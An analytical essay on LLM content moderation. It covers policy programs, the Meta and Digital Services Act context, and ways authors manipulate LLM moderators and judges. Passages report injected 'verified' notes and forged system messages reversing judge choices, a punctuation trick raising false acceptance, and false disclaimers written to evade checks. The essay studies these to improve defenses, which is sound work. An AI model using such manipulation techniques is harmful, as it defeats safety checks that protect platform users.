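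| Task | gpt-5.4-nano, full policy | gpt-5.4-nano, program | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, program | gpt-5.5, full policy | gemini-3.1-pro, full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Escalation | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Plan | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tile-match | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The programs made a weak model much better, and brought a cheap one close to two frontier models that were reasoning at length. But the frontier models had only the written policy, while the search had fitted its programs to labelled examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash allows a fairer comparison, because prompt-optimisation methods had used the same starting examples to improve its instructions. It scored 0.93, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.89 on the four tasks with the better of two optimised prompts, and 0.93, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.89 with SCOPE's programs.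 For this capable model, splitting the policy made a clear difference only on the second task.

The search for Gemini 3.5 Flash on Coaching ended with a single predicate, which in effect puts the policy back in the prompt. The search rewards accuracy regardless of how much of the policy each predicate contains, so a platform that wanted protection from arguments in the content would have to add that as a separate goal.

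The gains in stability and cost are larger. Over five runs of Tile-match, two cheap models running the program changed 5% to 7% of their verdicts at least once, compared with 26% for gemini-3.1-pro and 37% for gpt-5.5. Running a program cost 9 to 47 times less than giving gemini-3.1-pro the full policy, excluding the one-off cost of the search.

In SCOPE, "adversarial" describes examples that expose mistakes in the program. Adding them raised accuracy by four to six points on three tasks and had no effect on Escalation. Mazza and Levi did not test content designed to deceive the finished program.

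### PolicyGuard and the value of evidence

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), at Fujitsu Research India, applied a similar division to contracts. Their system, *PolicyGuard*, checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's guidelines on what such agreements should contain. It first has a language model rewrite each guideline as a logical formula, then write a true-or-false question for every fact in the formula.

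One rule concerns agreements that define confidential information too broadly. It applies if the definition covers written material without requiring a confidentiality label, covers spoken information without requiring written confirmation, or drops the labelling requirement altogether. For each contract, the system retrieves the relevant passages, and a language model answers the five questions needed to check the rule and points to supporting text. Z3, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then works out from the answers whether the rule applies.

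Malik and colleagues tested 95 guidelines on five real contracts, using reference answers checked by the company's legal team. PolicyGuard, running on GPT-4.1, was right 93.4% of the time. The same model was right 75.8% of the time when it received the guideline and the contract and decided directly. Calling every clause acceptable would have been right 86.5% of the time, so the F1 score for finding problems is more informative. PolicyGuard's F1 score was 73.7%, and the best prompting method's was 42.9%. Over ten runs, 97.0% of PolicyGuard's decisions stayed the same.

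Nearly half of the improvement came from clearer rules, which a platform could adopt without moving anything out of the prompt. In the repeated runs, direct prompting scored 76.1% with the original guidelines and 84.4% when the prompt also included PolicyGuard's more precise versions of them. Clearer rules did less for stability. Even with them, the share of decisions that were right in all ten runs was 5.1 points below the single-run accuracy, compared with 1.3 points for the full system.

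Asking a model for evidence makes it harder for the model to invent a fact, but does little against an author who invents one, because the author's false sentence then serves as the evidence. Malik and colleagues created contract passages that broke the rules, to check that each rule could detect a violation, but they didn't write any to mislead the model. SCOPE and PolicyGuard therefore show that policy programs can be accurate and consistent, but don't measure how well they resist deception.

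### The capsule ad in a policy program

A program for the cure rule can be very short:

```python
def review(ad, seller):
    cure = ask("Does this text claim that the product cures a disease?", ad.text)
    if cure == "no":
        return "allow"
    if register.has_licence(holder=seller.verified_name, product=seller.product):
        return "allow"
    return "reject"
```

Here `ask` sends one question and the ad's text to a small model, and `register` looks up the public register of medicines. The capsule company writes that its product cures diabetes and is a licensed medicine. The model finds a cure claim, the register has no matching licence, and the program rejects the ad. Repeating the licence claim wouldn't change the result, because none of the questions to the model are about it. An honest manufacturer gets its ad approved without mentioning a licence.

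If the program looked up whatever licence number appeared in the ad, the company could copy a number from someone else's medicine. The platform therefore has to get the seller's name by checking the seller's identity. A company that holds a licence for one product might still enter that product's name when advertising another, so the platform also needs some way to confirm what is on sale.

The company can still try to influence the model's answer to the first question by disguising the cure claim or arguing that "restores normal blood sugar for good" doesn't promise a cure. The predicate can include a definition that covers such phrases, but the model still has to apply it to words the company chose.

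Moving a check into an extractor prevents content from arguing with it, but an author can still evade the check by disguising the content. A sentence counter in one of SCOPE's example programs looks for a semicolon, or for closing punctuation followed by a capital letter, so it would count two sentences as one if the second began in lower case.

### When no register can help

If the platform also lets people repeat a false health claim to warn others about it, the program needs another predicate: "Does this post warn readers against the claim?" The answer is yes for the diabetes charity's caption, and also for the same caption posted by the capsule company. The code can also check facts the platform has on record, such as whether the account sells the capsules or has taken money from someone who does. A link to the shop would be another sign. But if the company pays a stranger in cash to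 post the "warning", the platform has no record of the connection, and the verdict depends on how the model reads one caption.

The program still gives the platform some control over the risk. The platform can test that predicate in isolation, with true and false captions, and count how often it determines the outcome. If the policy were in the prompt instead, the platform would have to infer from the model's explanation which exception the model had applied, and such explanations are unreliable.

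### What outside checks are worth

Checking facts outside the ad can reduce fraud even when it doesn't establish whether the ad's claims are true. The best-documented example is checking advertisers' identities. In Meta's own tests, mandatory verification in places such as Taiwan and Singapore immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%, according to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025). In Taiwan, unverified advertisers had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

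Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in scam ads that impersonate someone. It had also introduced fines, a reporting portal and its own AI system for scanning ads, so the falls can't be attributed to verification alone.

A reporter who set up test scam ads found that Meta's system would not let them run in Taiwan or Singapore (Taipei Times, 2025). Changing the ads' wording would not have removed that restriction. But Meta's documents show that when verification blocked an ad in one country, its systems showed the ad more often in others.

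Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Its spokesperson told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. A verified company can still lie about its capsules, but verification lets the program look up that company's licence.

### Does splitting a decision make it safer?

Splitting a decision also creates more places to attack. Suppose the program rejects an ad only if it claims a cure, names a disease, refers to a product on sale, isn't satire and isn't a warning. That takes five answers, and changing any one of them gets the ad approved. If an advertiser can argue each answer round 5% of the time, and the five chances are independent, the formula for repeated tries also gives the chance that at least one answer changes:

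$$1-(1-0.05)^5 = 1-0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If five questions each failed 5% of the time, at least one would fail about 23% of the time, so a single judgment that failed 10% of the time would be safer. To bring the combined rate down to 5%, each question would have to fail only about 1% of the time. Looking up two of the five answers outside the ad would reduce the combined rate to about 14%.

The chances are probably not independent. One misleading caption might affect the answers on both satire and warnings, and if one argument fails on an ad, the others may fail too. The total could be anywhere from 5%, if all the arguments worked on the same ads, to 25%, if no two worked on the same ad.

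How a policy combines the answers matters more than how many questions it asks. If an ad breaks five rules and any one violation is enough to reject it, the advertiser has to change all five answers. If an exception requires two independent signs of an honest purpose, and the advertiser can fake each one 5% of the time, the chance of faking both is one in 400. A platform that splits a policy into questions should therefore look for any single answer that can release banned content, and also require a second condition or an outside fact before releasing it.

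The closest experiment comes from the AI company Scale AI. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Jev and 13 similar *decision models*. Each model picked the better of two responses to a question, one right and one wrong. Subramanian then added a note to the wrong response claiming that someone had verified it, and counted how many correct choices the note reversed. In a second version, the model answered nine to twelve yes-or-no questions about each response separately, and the system averaged the answers.

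| Decision model | Choices reversed, single question | Choices reversed, checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% | 19.8% |
| Clef-flash | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| Kev-4B | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3% | 4.9% |
| Span-02 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| d1 | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| DReX-Max | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The checklist reduced the note's effect on ten of the 14 models and increased it on four. It also made DReX-Max, the most resistant model, more vulnerable to a forged system message, which reversed 21.7% of its choices with the checklist and 5.1% without it. Choosing a resistant model made more difference than splitting the question. The larger language models in the study resisted the note well without a checklist. Haiku 5.5, a newer relative of Claude Haiku 4.5, chose correctly more often when the note was present, apparently because it treated the note as a bad sign.

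Splitting might work less well in a policy program than these results suggest. Averaging a dozen answers dilutes the effect of one wrong answer, whereas in a program one wrong answer can decide the verdict. The checklist also stopped the model from comparing the two responses side by side, which may account for part of the change. And unlike a claim about why someone posted something, a claim that an answer has been verified can be safely ignored, because it is never needed to judge whether the answer is right.

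A model can get even a very narrow question wrong. Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, asked Jev whether the final number in an answer matched a reference number. The final number was always wrong, though the right one appeared earlier in the answer. Adding one punctuation mark between the two numbers raised Jev's false acceptance rate from 1.0% to 26.0% over 200 questions. This happened only when the software sent the parts of the request in alphabetical order. When it sent the same content in the original order, Jev accepted none of the wrong answers.

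Liu's version of Jev passed the basic accuracy checks under both orders, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, made no such mistakes in the trials it completed. Liu points out that ordinary code could have compared the two numbers. Splitting a policy helps most when it uncovers questions like this one, which don't need a model.

### Translating the policy

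*Confidently Wrong* (2026) distinguishes between applying a rule correctly and having the right rule. Language models often fail on rules with three levels of exceptions, which fits their wider weakness at working out how rules relate. A rule engine can't make that kind of mistake, but it only guarantees that it follows the rule as someone coded it. If the coded rule doesn't match the policy, the engine can't detect the mismatch and will apply the wrong rule every time.

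The mistakes can be hard to notice. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes using a language model from January 2024 to turn legal statements into code. Some of the code called functions that didn't exist, so it failed at once and was easy to correct. The code for three statements ran and looked plausible but was wrong, and the errors were noticed only while the paper was being prepared. Newer models translate better, but someone still has to run test cases with known answers.

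*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) lists several recurring errors: lost qualifiers, rules applied to the wrong people or situations, mistakes with nested exceptions, and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that translating legal text into logic can add assumptions not in the text.

SCOPE gives an example of a lost distinction. Under the customer-service policy, a repeated request doesn't count towards the three if the customer adds information that changes the situation. A predicate narrowed this to information that changes what the customer needs. In a test conversation, a customer first asked for a refund because a blender hadn't arrived, then reported that the tracking page showed someone had signed for it. The customer still wanted a refund, so the program counted a repetition. Under the policy, the message shouldn't have counted,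 because it changed the situation from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery.

One of SCOPE's adversaries found that error. A platform can also check the translation directly, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does for an airline's rules. It numbers the requirements in the policy and checks that each one has a counterpart in the code. It then has a model that hasn't seen the original policy describe each coded rule in plain language, and compares the description with the original. A third check compares the program's decisions with a language model's reading of the policy, but agreement may only mean that both misread it in the same way. Mazza and Levi have the same difficulty, because they judge correctness by the teacher model's interpretation. They call verifying such programs an open problem.

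### Exceptions nobody foresaw

A perfect translation also preserves the policy's gaps. The short program above would approve an ad claiming that a licensed cough medicine cures diabetes, because it only checks that a licence exists. Whoever wrote the policy surely meant a licence for that disease, but didn't say so. The program would also reject a museum's post about a miracle tonic from the 1890s. An LLM moderator with the whole policy might recognise both problems, but it might also believe a false claim that a post comes from a museum.

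Platforms may lose less flexibility than it seems, because they already try to keep discretion out of most decisions. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small model for labelling content, describes the policies that frontline reviewers apply as intentionally black and white. Most of those reviewers are not allowed to use their own judgment. Specialist teams can consider what a policy was meant to achieve, but they have time for only a tiny fraction of cases.

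People also have to maintain the program. With policy-as-prompt, a small edit to the text can shift verdicts anywhere. A program allows narrower repairs, as three cases from Malik and colleagues show. In the first, a question asked whether information had to carry a confidentiality label "at the time of disclosure", which was stricter than the policy, so reviewers reworded only that question. In the second, the model answered every question correctly but the formula combined the answers badly, so they changed the formula. In the third, the rule worked as intended, but lawyers decided that the clause it flagged was harmless in that contract. They recorded an exception for that contract and kept the rule unchanged, because narrowing it might have let through a bad clause later.

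A moderation program would probably need repairs more often than a contract checker, because some people change their wording after every rejection and registers sometimes go offline or change their format.

### Sending undecided cases to people

A program can return a third verdict, "send to a person", and can use the model's confidence to choose those cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two decision models, Jev and Laya, on five moderation datasets. They found that Jev's confidence was useful for choosing posts to review in several settings, though its probabilities weren't consistently accurate. Laya's confidence was less useful for identifying its likely errors.

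When nobody is trying to deceive a model, sending only its least certain cases to a second model can avoid a lot of expensive review. In one of Subramanian's tests, a decision model sent its 17% least certain cases to Claude Opus 5.5, and the two together scored 91.7%, the same as Opus alone. On a harder test, it sent 41% of cases and the two scored 91.5%, three points below Opus. The method may fail almost completely against a false claim, as it did in Yao and colleagues' news-sorting experiment.

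A policy program offers another way to choose cases for human review. It can record where each answer came from and send a case to a person whenever the verdict depends on a claim that only the author has made. For the "warning" exception, this covers any post that repeats a cure claim, appears to warn against it, and comes from an account whose links to the seller the platform can't establish. The choice doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a more convincing caption doesn't help the author avoid review.

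The number of reviewers needed depends on how common such posts are. If a platform reviewed a million items a day and 1% met those conditions, people would have to examine 10,000 cases. At five minutes each, that is about 830 hours of work a day, or just over a hundred full-time reviewers for one exception in one policy. Reviewers would also need evidence beyond the post, such as payment records or a reply from the charity named in the caption, because otherwise they would know no more than the model did. Holding back a paid advertisement for a day while they wait for that evidence does little harm, but a warning about a dangerous product may be of little use a day late.

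## What do honest users lose if the moderator stops listening?

A moderator that ignored everything authors claim about their purpose would be much harder to persuade, but it would also ignore many true claims. Suppose 1,000 posts quote a terrorist group with a caption saying the author is reporting on it, and 800 of the authors are honest. Believing every caption would leave up the 200 dishonest posts, while ignoring the captions would remove the 800 honest ones as well. Ignoring the captions would be the better policy only if leaving up a dishonest post did more than four times as much harm as removing an honest one. That might be true of bomb-making instructions, but probably not of a slogan.

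The share of honest authors also depends on how the moderator responds to captions. If captions always sway it, more liars will write them, but if they never do, honest people lose their reason to explain themselves.

### What a deaf moderator removes

Meta tried something close to this with the Arabic word "shaheed", which roughly means "martyr" but has several other meanings. It banned the word whenever a user applied it to someone Meta considers a terrorist. In *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*, the Oversight Board calls the effect on free expression discriminatory and disproportionate, and urges Meta to end the blanket ban. Meta admitted that its approach could have wrongly removed large amounts of content.

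A written exception does not always help. In a case about a removed post that reported on a terrorist regime, the Oversight Board criticised Meta's default of removing such posts unless the user makes their intention to report clear. Two reviewers had each decided that the post broke the rules.

In a 2019 study with two human rights organisations, Syrian Archive and WITNESS, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that platforms enforcing rules against extremism were also removing activism, counter-speech, satire and evidence of war crimes. Losing evidence is especially serious because someone who films an airstrike may be unable to appeal. Eidelman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes dozens of Tunisian, Syrian and Palestinian journalists and activists who said Facebook had deactivated their accounts under its ban on praising or supporting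 terrorist groups. They had been covering human rights abuses and airstrikes on civilians.

Sources disagree about whether algorithms or moderators made the errors behind the most quoted number on wrongful removals. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a pair of posts for EFF, write that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An Associated Press story on the documents, published by MPR News as *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (October 2021), attributes the 77% to one internal report but says moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content.

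The two accounts differ on whether people or software made the mistakes, and neither makes clear what the 77% is a share of. It probably means that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, a precision of 23%, because it is not believable that Facebook flagged more than three-quarters of all harmless posts in its third most common language. At that precision, if Facebook had flagged 10,000 posts out of a million, 7,700 of those would have been harmless, which is less than 1% of all the harmless posts. That is still a terrible record for people who post about a war. The same documents show that Facebook had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed.

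During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta deleted related Arabic content at a far greater rate than Hebrew content, according to The Intercept's (2022) account of a report that the consultancy BSR wrote for Meta. Meta said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted the findings. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports on a study in which Arabic-speaking annotators judged deleted Facebook posts about the conflict. More than half of the almost 450 posts should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025).

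Facebook may not have considered some of those removals mistakes. One deleted post was a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, a founder of Hamas, and none of the annotators personally wanted it removed. Hamas was on Facebook's list of banned groups, so Facebook could have read the prayer as praise. A moderator that understood posts better would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the rule should be.

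Nearly all of these cases predate LLM moderators. They show what happens when filters and overstretched reviewers miss an author's purpose. A language model might be better at recognizing it, and these cases are a reason to be careful about giving up that ability in order to stop people who lie about their purpose.

Honest users also change their wording to avoid moderation. Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech*, a longer version of the Associated Press story, describes Palestinians who avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner". A journalist in Gaza who had lost his page many times put symbols or spaces between the letters when he named militant groups. Sellers of banned products use the same tricks. A filter that treats disguised words as a warning sign, as email filters can, would count them against honest users too.

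### What Meta's staff say, and what Meta replies

In November 2026 the Guardian published Aisha Down's account of what several Meta employees thought of the company's move to AI review. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the article's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Harrison Dupré recounts that they also said affected users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee said even knowing someone at Meta was little help with a nuanced case.

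Meta introduced the new systems while it was cutting staff, so readers of the account cannot separate the effects of the two. Appeals might be going badly because language models read them, or because too few people are left to handle the hard ones. The employees are also anonymous, and each sees only part of the company.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, adds a count from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the count depends on which cases reach the group, and it does not show how many of the takedowns were wrong or whether a language model made them.

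Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more actual violations. It also said that users can appeal, and denied enforcing its rules by political affiliation.

Both percentages are relative, and Meta did not give the numbers they were calculated from. A 13% drop in mistakes could mean going from 100 wrong removals per 1,000 to 87, or from 10 to about nine.

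The averages are also compatible with what the staff describe. For example, reviewers might make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Arabic, while an AI system makes 720 in English and 150 in Arabic. The system would then make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in Arabic.

The total number of violations a moderator finds doesn't show how well it catches posts written to deceive. Suppose there are 10,000 violations, and 100 of them carry a well-made false claim of purpose. Reviewers find 6,000 violations, including 60 of those 100. An AI system could find 6,600, or 10% more, without catching any of the 100.

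The test might not even record those misses. To count mistakes, Meta needs someone to supply the correct answer for each post. If that person sees only the post, a convincing false caption will fool them too, and the test will score the model's wrong verdict as right. A test on past content also cannot show what advertisers and spammers will write once they know a language model will read it. To find out, Meta would have to run the paired tests described earlier, with true and false claims, and publish the results by language.

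### What European law requires

In the European Union, a platform may not simply stop listening to its users. Three articles of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), as adopted, are the most relevant.

Article 14 requires a platform's terms to explain how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review. The platform must enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The article does not require moderators to read every caption, but a platform that knowingly removed 800 honest news posts to stop 200 dishonest ones would struggle to show that it had acted proportionately.

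Article 17 requires a platform to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts content for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the content breaks that rule, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. Deceptive commercial content in high volume, such as spam from networks of fake accounts, is exempt. That exemption would not allow a platform to withhold reasons from the company selling plant-extract capsules over a single ad.

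Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain for free. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to show that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay, so it has to consider the user's argument. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too, so the channel can also be used for smearing. The article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires a reasoned decision taken "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means. Small companies are exempt from Article 20 but not from the other two.

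The word "supervision" alone does not settle how much attention an employee has to pay. A person who reads and decides each complaint clearly satisfies the rule, unlike a model that decides everything alone. A model that drafts thousands of decisions for an employee to approve in seconds falls somewhere in between.

The law therefore allows a platform to have its first moderator ignore claims of purpose and to consider them at a second stage. An honest user whose news report is restored after a week would still have lost most of its readers.

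It is disputed whether Meta's own appeal channel is open enough. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the appeal process does not appear to let people give explanations or supporting evidence. This seems to conflict with the feature, described earlier, that lets people add context to an appeal, but both may be true if choosing a reason such as "it was a joke" from a list does not count as explaining.

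### Three positions, one gap

The Oversight Board sees promise in LLM moderators. Its call for public comments on 1 October 2026 lists possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, better moderation in languages with little training data, and less psychological harm to reviewers. The risks it lists are bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and unreliable protection of human rights in a crisis. The Board, which has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, asks for advice on when to send cases to people, how to handle appeals, and how to test and audit the models.

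EFF is more sceptical but does not call for a ban on automated moderation. EFF's York and McSherry accept that automation can spare people from looking at horrific material and might become more accurate. They want it to help human moderators instead of replacing them, and they want regular audits for bias, particularly in conflict zones and less widely used languages. They also want users to be able to give context when they appeal, and human moderators to decide every appeal. That last demand goes further than Article 20, which only requires qualified staff to supervise those decisions.

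CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, is more worried about hate that stays up. One example in its October comment to the Board is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice-box emoji standing for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar.

The Board does not ask about users who manipulate the moderator in its call, although respondents could raise the subject under its question about testing. EFF does not discuss it in its posts either. CyberWell comes closest, warning that people use humour and disclaimers to evade moderation. Such a disclaimer is an embedded argument. CyberWell treats it mainly as a problem of interpretation that a model could solve with enough context to recognise the hate behind the joke. That approach would not catch a false disclaimer worded exactly like an honest one.

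EFF and CyberWell both want the moderator to consider more context, EFF to keep permitted posts up and CyberWell to catch banned ones. A platform that followed EFF's advice on appeals without planning for false claims would give dishonest users another chance to argue. If it followed CyberWell's advice by distrusting every disclaimer, it would remove posts by people whose disclaimers were sincere.

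### Asking for evidence

A platform can ask users to support a claim instead of just making it. Suppose it asks the authors of the 1,000 captions for a link to their published report or some other record of their work. If 80% of the honest authors can supply this and only 10% of the others can fake it, the request sorts the posts as follows:

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | 640 | 20 |
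| Did not | 160 | 180 |

Only 3% of the posts with evidence are dishonest, compared with 20% of all posts. But nearly half of the authors without evidence are honest, so the platform can't treat missing evidence as proof of a lie. These 160 honest authors are likely to include witnesses in war zones, small outlets and people who would be in danger if they identified themselves, who are already hurt most by wrongful removals.

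If an appeal form offers only a list of reasons, an honest user who has proof can't submit it. Adding a space for evidence would help honest users more than liars, provided that the platform checks what people send.

Some exceptions don't suit this approach. Nobody should have to prove their sexuality or ethnicity to a company before using a reclaimed slur about themselves. A platform should probably believe the speaker unless something else suggests abuse, such as a post aimed at a particular person. This would leave up some abuse, but the alternative is to silence the group the rule is meant to protect.

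### Sending the rest to people

In the example, 340 posts without evidence remain. Human reviewers could judge these instead of all 1,000, which would make EFF's demand for human decisions cheaper to meet.

Human reviewers are limited by their knowledge and time. Facebook's moderators for Arabic were mostly Moroccans, who, according to the leaked documents, struggled with the language's roughly 30 dialects and sometimes relied on Google Translate. A model that reads a dialect well may judge an ordinary post in it better than they could.

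Liars can also exploit a rule that sends every claimed exception to a human reviewer, because false claims take less work to make in bulk than to review. Facebook's former head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa said of Israeli agencies' takedown requests, "They flood our system". Spammers could do the same with appeals. Giving priority to accounts with a good record would reduce the problem, but newcomers would wait longer.

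### Reasons that do not coach

Article 17 requires platforms to explain their decisions, and evaders can learn from those explanations what to write. How much they learn depends on the reason for the decision. If Meta tells a user that it removed a post because the caption did not condemn the group it quotes, any user can add a condemnation. If Meta says that it could not confirm the post was news reporting and invites the user to send the published article, an honest reporter knows what to send, but someone falsely claiming to report news still has to produce an article.

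Coaching is sometimes harmless, as with YouTube's advice to explain a crash in the footage itself. It is dangerous when users can meet a condition by writing a false sentence.

A statement of reasons has to identify the rule and the facts, but it does not have to include the model's confidence or a list of wordings that would have passed. For the capsule ad, the platform could say that the ad claims to cure diabetes and that the public register shows no matching licence. An honest manufacturer could get the register corrected, while the capsule company would learn nothing it could use.
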